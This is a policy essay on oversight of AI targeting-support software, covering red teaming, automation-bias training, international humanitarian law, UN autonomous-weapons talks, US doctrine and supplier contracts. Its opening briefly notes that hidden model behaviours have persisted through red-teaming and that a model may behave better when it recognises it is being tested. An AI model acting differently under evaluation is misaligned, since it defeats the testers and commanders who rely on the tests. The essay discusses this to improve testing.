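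Red teams produce better evidence when they succeed than when they fail. If a team makes 300 attempts of one kind and none works, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent. At that rate, an enemy who can send 200 documents might expect two to get through. Rosen and Anderson-Samways cite research in which hidden behaviours persisted despite red-teaming. A model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose realistic simulated "military ranges", where testers can put a model under time pressure in an escalating crisis. Greater realism should make it harder for the model to recognise the test.

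Monitoring after release can catch what the tests missed if someone establishes what each strike hit. Incentives may discourage this. In 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency completed a full damage assessment of US strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, which contradicted President Trump's claim that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's capabilities. The agency's director later lost his job. One of Cohen's sources said that Pentagon and Central Command leaders did not want a repeat of that episode after Minab. If that is right, there was pressure against the assessment that could have shown how a false target passed review.

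### What operators learn, and practice without the system

Training can help people notice a failure and know how to respond. CSET recommends exams for anyone who operates decision-support software in lethal operations, regular certification of whole units, and an officer in each unit who collects reports of AI failures. Commanders would also set when, where and under what conditions staff may use a system. For example, a unit could stop using a vehicle classifier in snow until it had tested the classifier on local winter images. These recommendations are reasonable, but CSET's summary includes no evidence of how much they reduce errors.

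An experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), *Misuse of automated decision aids*, is more informative about what to teach. Its 24 participants managed a simulated industrial process with software that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced the software's rare failures during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, although the training did not eliminate complacency. This suggests that officers should encounter false outputs in training, with the real screen and a real deadline, instead of only hearing about them in a lecture. The West Point comparison did not test such training.

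Trained analysts also need a way to report doubts about a target, so that their doubts do not go unread like the 2019 remark about the Minab site. Kaine asked Hegseth what formal procedures analysts have for reporting such concerns, and what review follows. A useful exercise would also test this process by having an analyst question a seeded target and recording whether the objection reaches the person approving the target list.

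Staff who work only through the software may lose the skill they need to check it. The Decoder reports that Jack Shanahan, the first director of Project Maven, called targeting a moribund career field and said that even in 2017 he could barely find people for it. The shortage therefore began before the current software, which could relieve or hide it.

Armed forces can practise working without AI. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars in 2015, partly because an enemy might disrupt GPS. A headquarters could switch off its AI tools for one shift a month and build target files from the original images and reports. If the 20 reviewers in the earlier example could once handle 200 targets a day by hand and now manage 80, the commander learns how much her force depends on the software. The exercise slows work during that shift, so commanders are likely to cancel it during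 a war, when staff rely on the system most.

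## Legal and contractual responsibility for checking

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. This duty applies whether a false output results from an old record, enemy manipulation or a model's error. If there is doubt about whether a school or house is being used for military purposes, Article 52 requires the attacker to presume that it is not.

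The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. The law of armed conflict also applies to autonomous weapons (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026), so an army keeps its existing duties when it adopts new technology.

### Feasible checks when commanders set the pace

A 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons, which the United States has ratified, defines feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible" given the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. A battery under rocket fire can therefore lawfully check less than a headquarters planning next month's attack.

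The definition is harder to apply when the attacker created the time pressure. An officer with seven minutes per target cannot do a check that takes an hour. But someone decided to have 1,000 targets ready in five days, and Article 57 also binds those who plan an attack. The planners could have struck the sites with recent records first and left the rest until staff had checked them.

Cutting the time spent checking targets can be lawful, because speed can be a military advantage. For example, boats at a naval base may leave after the first explosion. Planners have to weigh that advantage separately for each target, because the need to hit a missile base on the first morning does not make it necessary to hit a minor building at the same time.

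Some of the preparation for checking targets has to happen long before an attack. In 2000 a committee advising the prosecutor of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia reviewed NATO's bombing campaign and wrote that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence on targets. An army that neglects its records for ten years cannot fully excuse itself by citing a lack of time in the final week. But the law does not specify how many analysts are enough, so it is difficult to show that a particular staff cut was itself a breach.

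### The reasonable commander

Courts judge an attacker's decision by what a reasonable commander would have concluded at the time, so a commander is not guilty just because a building later turns out to have been a clinic. In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected, "making reasonable use of the information available".

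Lawyers disagree about whether relying on a system with a good record meets this standard. Those who think it does argue that commanders already rely on radar operators and analysts whose work they cannot repeat. On this view, if tests show that a classifier identifies vehicles better than the staff do, a commander who ignored it might be acting unreasonably.

The argument against relying on a system's good track record is that the record describes average performance, while the law requires a judgment about the specific target. Reasonable use of information can include opening a photograph or asking how old a piece of data is. Trabucco and Larsen recommend that Danish commanders receive enough information about a system's training, testing and risks to meet the standard. On that view, a commander has to know both that the system usually works and what the tests covered.

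The two positions differ less than they appear to. A system's good track record can justify relying on it for the task that testers examined, as long as nothing in the file suggests otherwise. A commander could reasonably accept a vehicle label in clear weather on that basis. She would have a much weaker case if she assumed the intelligence was current because no warning appeared, when nobody had established that the system checked for age. If she had read an alert that the intelligence was old, the system's track record would hardly help her.

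The standard can also excuse everyone involved in a mistake. The committee that reviewed NATO's campaign advised against holding the aircrew or senior leaders criminally responsible for bombing the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, because others had given them the wrong target. The United States agreed to pay $28 million to China for the damage and $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead. The prospect of paying gives a state a reason to prevent such errors even if no individual is punished, but it does not require any particular analyst or planner to check the record.

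### Rules written for weapons

More specific rules might assign responsibility for checking, but most of them were written for weapons. The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing and requires designers to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it applies only to weapon systems. The update that President Trump ordered in June 2026 may have changed these details.

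The exclusion is narrower than it sounds. The 2023 text's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes one whose software flags possible targets for an operator, provided that the operator selects which to engage. If a missile launcher's own software flags a truck, the directive's testing rules apply. If a separate platform flags the same truck and an officer passes the coordinates to the launcher, the platform can fall outside those rules, even though the officer may see much the same thing on her screen in both cases.

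Article 36 of Additional Protocol I is broader and requires states to determine whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would break international law in some or all circumstances. Trabucco and Larsen conclude that it is unclear whether decision-support systems need such a review. They discuss legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska's argument that software can lead to an attack through a chain of recommendations even if it never fires a weapon. Two of her criteria are whether the system could make it harder for a state to obey the law and whether it is integral to military decisions. A platform that ranks targets would seem to meet both.

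A review before purchase would still have limits. Wood and colleagues observe that people can rarely tell from a system alone whether its use will be permissible, because so much depends on context. Reviewers could approve a ranking program after testing it on current records, and a headquarters could then load ten-year-old records. A useful review would have to set conditions, such as a maximum age for the data, and somebody would have to enforce them after the purchase.

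Denmark is a useful comparison because it has ratified the protocol and is bound by Article 36. Its army is working with the Danish company Systematic on software to draft orders faster, and has given private companies access to exercise plans to help them build such tools. Yet Trabucco and Larsen report that Danish law does not govern AI in the military's dealings with commercial firms. The EU's AI Act generally excludes military systems, but it may apply to civilian technology that an army repurposes. Denmark passed legislation when its police adopted Palantir's technology, and Trabucco and Larsen suggest that the armed forces learn from that experience. They also recommend assessing new command systems against the EU's checklist for trustworthy AI.

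### Automation bias in international texts

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy covers decision support. The United States launched it in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. It calls on these states to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". It also asks for rigorous testing and for methods that defence personnel can audit. But the declaration is not legally binding, and an army could satisfy the training clause with a lecture, without measuring how many false outputs its officers catch.

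United Nations talks could produce stronger rules for a narrower group of systems. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. In its draft of 18 December 2025, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), the group proposed that states "implement measures to prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". It also called for legal reviews, realistic simulations, training and interfaces that people can understand.

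The draft presents these measures as additions to states' legal obligations. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement by an international campaign, asked the group to delete the phrase "in addition to their legal obligations" so that the measures could become requirements. Even with that change, the draft would not say how a state is to show that it has reduced automation bias, or by how much.

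The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair, Robert in den Bosch, said at a preparatory meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had forced last-minute changes, including the deletion of important paragraphs. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from the day before adoption, Peru welcomed the late draft's provisions on automation bias. Chile regretted that the draft no longer treated explainability as equal to predictability, reliability and traceability. This is a loss for an officer who has to check an output, because a system can be predictable on average and still give her no way to see why it chose a particular building.

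The group's December draft defines the systems it covers as those that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. This definition excludes most decision-support software, including software that proposes targets when a person orders each strike.

According to a United Nations transcript of the group's last day, the chair clarified this definition by distinguishing between a class of targets within which a weapon makes its own choice and a specific group, such as a particular formation, that the personnel "have themselves determined". Suppose software proposes a formation, an officer accepts it after five seconds and a weapon then attacks the vehicles in it. She has formally determined the group, but she may have used almost no judgement. The clarification leaves open how much of her own thinking "determined" requires.

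Turkey, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, stated for the record that the text's references to control and human judgement create no new legal standards. Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for additional restrictions and that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control. Both countries joined the consensus, so governments that agreed to the text may still disagree about what it would require of them.

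The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with a two-year extension of talks on autonomous weapons. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group may now develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to start negotiating a binding instrument, as 163 states had urged in a UN committee the month before. The convention works by consensus, so any country can block an agreement. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that activists blamed Russia and the United States for the softer outcome.

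A person approved the target of the Minab strike, so even a binding treaty by 2028 would probably not have covered the software used beforehand unless negotiators widened the definition.

### American doctrine and legislation

US targeting doctrine applies to targets that software proposes. According to a Bloomberg report carried by the Los Angeles Times, the non-public revision of April 2026 makes commanders responsible for the decision to prioritise and strike a target, and requires commanders and planners to distinguish military objectives from civilian ones. Under a new section, which the Joint Staff called a "key update", combatant commands are to consider criteria for positively identifying a target.

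Vetting, the check of the intelligence behind a target, is still an "optional process". According to former officials, it includes a review of new images and of any disagreement about what a target is. It would therefore have a good chance of revealing an analyst's doubt about a building. The doctrine makes the commander responsible for the decision but lets her choose whether to order the check most likely to correct it.

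Vetting every target could overwhelm the agencies, but a narrower rule could require it for fixed targets last observed more than two years ago, and for any building if an analyst has recorded an objection to it. The commander would keep her discretion over the other targets.

Congress has mostly addressed testing, reporting and weapons. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 sets up the team that will write a framework for assessing AI models and requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of waivers under Directive 3000.09. The House and Senate drafts for fiscal 2027 would make the Pentagon hand over its report on the Minab strike, which might reveal who failed to check but would not assign the task for the next war. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, a 2026 bill, would bar the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation, but an officer's approval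 of a software-generated list would count as that authorisation.

The proposed Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act comes closest to assigning the duty to check. It would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets against a non-AI source, but that source would not have to be independent.

### What the supplier owes

The law of armed conflict puts the duty to verify on the attacker, and a purchase contract sets out which parts of the work the supplier does. After Minab, Palantir said it was not responsible for the data, but some Central Command staff had reportedly expected Maven to flag stale information. An analyst could skip a check because she thought the software had done it, even if the supplier kept its promises and the government owned the data.

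Lawsuits are unlikely to close this gap in the United States. After the *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, relatives of the dead sued the US government and companies that had helped build the Aegis system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the case. It held that the law barred claims arising from wartime combat, and that the companies owed no duty of care to people whom the military targeted, even by mistake.

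Suppliers also have a defence under *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). The Supreme Court protected military contractors from many claims over faulty designs if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor had warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. The last condition gives suppliers some reason to disclose known faults, but less reason to investigate how users misunderstand a product that works as specified.

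The contract is therefore the more promising place to assign each check. It could name who must do the check and what evidence would show that it was done.

| Check | Who is best placed to do it | What the contract or order could require |
|---|---|---|
| How old is the observation? | The supplier, in software | A visible date and an alert that passes acceptance tests |
| Is the record still true? | The intelligence agency that owns it | A deadline for reviewing fixed sites and objections |
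| Do users know what the software checks? | The supplier and the headquarters together | A test of users before they get access |
| Did anyone resolve the alert? | The approving commander | A new observation or a signed waiver |

The third row matters because an analyst on a night shift does not see the contract. If half of a unit's users wrongly answer that the platform searches public maps for schools, the supplier and the headquarters have found a fault that testing the software would not reveal.

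Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants some of this information on record before the government signs a contract. In April 2026 it proposed that suppliers demonstrate robustness, verification and explainability, among other standards, and document them on a model card. The card would list the tests performed, known failure modes and appropriate uses. ARI argues that brittleness and opacity are design problems that operators cannot fix in the field. It also warns that conditions are harder to impose after purchase, when programmes have gained supporters and units have come to depend on them.

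A model card could correct the false expectation about Maven by stating plainly that the software did not check the age of the intelligence. But certification covers the version the supplier submitted, and the Pentagon has already had to replace one language model with others. Each replacement would need a new card. Certified software can also draw on an uncertified database, so the government would need to publish the same kind of card for its own records.

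### The price in speed

The main objection to added checks is that they take time when an opponent is fighting fast. ARI accepts this premise, writing that the side that observes, decides and acts faster has a structural advantage, and that autonomous systems can keep working when an enemy jams their communications. A battery waiting for permission to shoot down a missile may be destroyed before permission arrives.

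ARI's own proposal would give a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with waivers for commanders and exclusions for urgent defence. This would take little time. At five seconds per engagement, 1,000 engagements would need about 83 minutes in total, or just over four minutes per person if 20 people worked in parallel. Five seconds may be enough to stop an obvious mistake, such as a weapon locking on to an ambulance, but nobody can establish what a building is used for in that time.

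Checking buildings takes much longer unless somebody selects which ones need it. The 20 reviewers in the earlier example, working 12-hour shifts, would need more than four days to spend an hour on each of 1,000 targets. If a comparison with outside maps flagged 40 of them, the reviewers could examine those in two hours. Few commanders could accept a four-day delay during a war, but a two-hour delay for 40 fixed sites is much easier to defend, particularly if the other 960 can go ahead. However, any target with a false record that the comparison missed would also go ahead.

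Much of the checking could also happen before the fighting starts. Reviewing a fixed site in peacetime costs money for staff and satellite time but does not slow operations, and it leaves the commander with fewer old records to worry about on the first day. This answers the objection for buildings that planners have had on file for years, but not for targets that appear during the war. For those, a short check and a clear right to refuse may be all that is feasible.

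An enemy could also exploit a mandatory check by adding false schools to public maps. If this raised the number of flagged sites from 40 to 400, the reviewers would need 20 working hours instead of two. Commanders would therefore need the power to waive the check. To keep waivers from becoming routine, the rule could require commanders to state, for each site, what they would lose by waiting.
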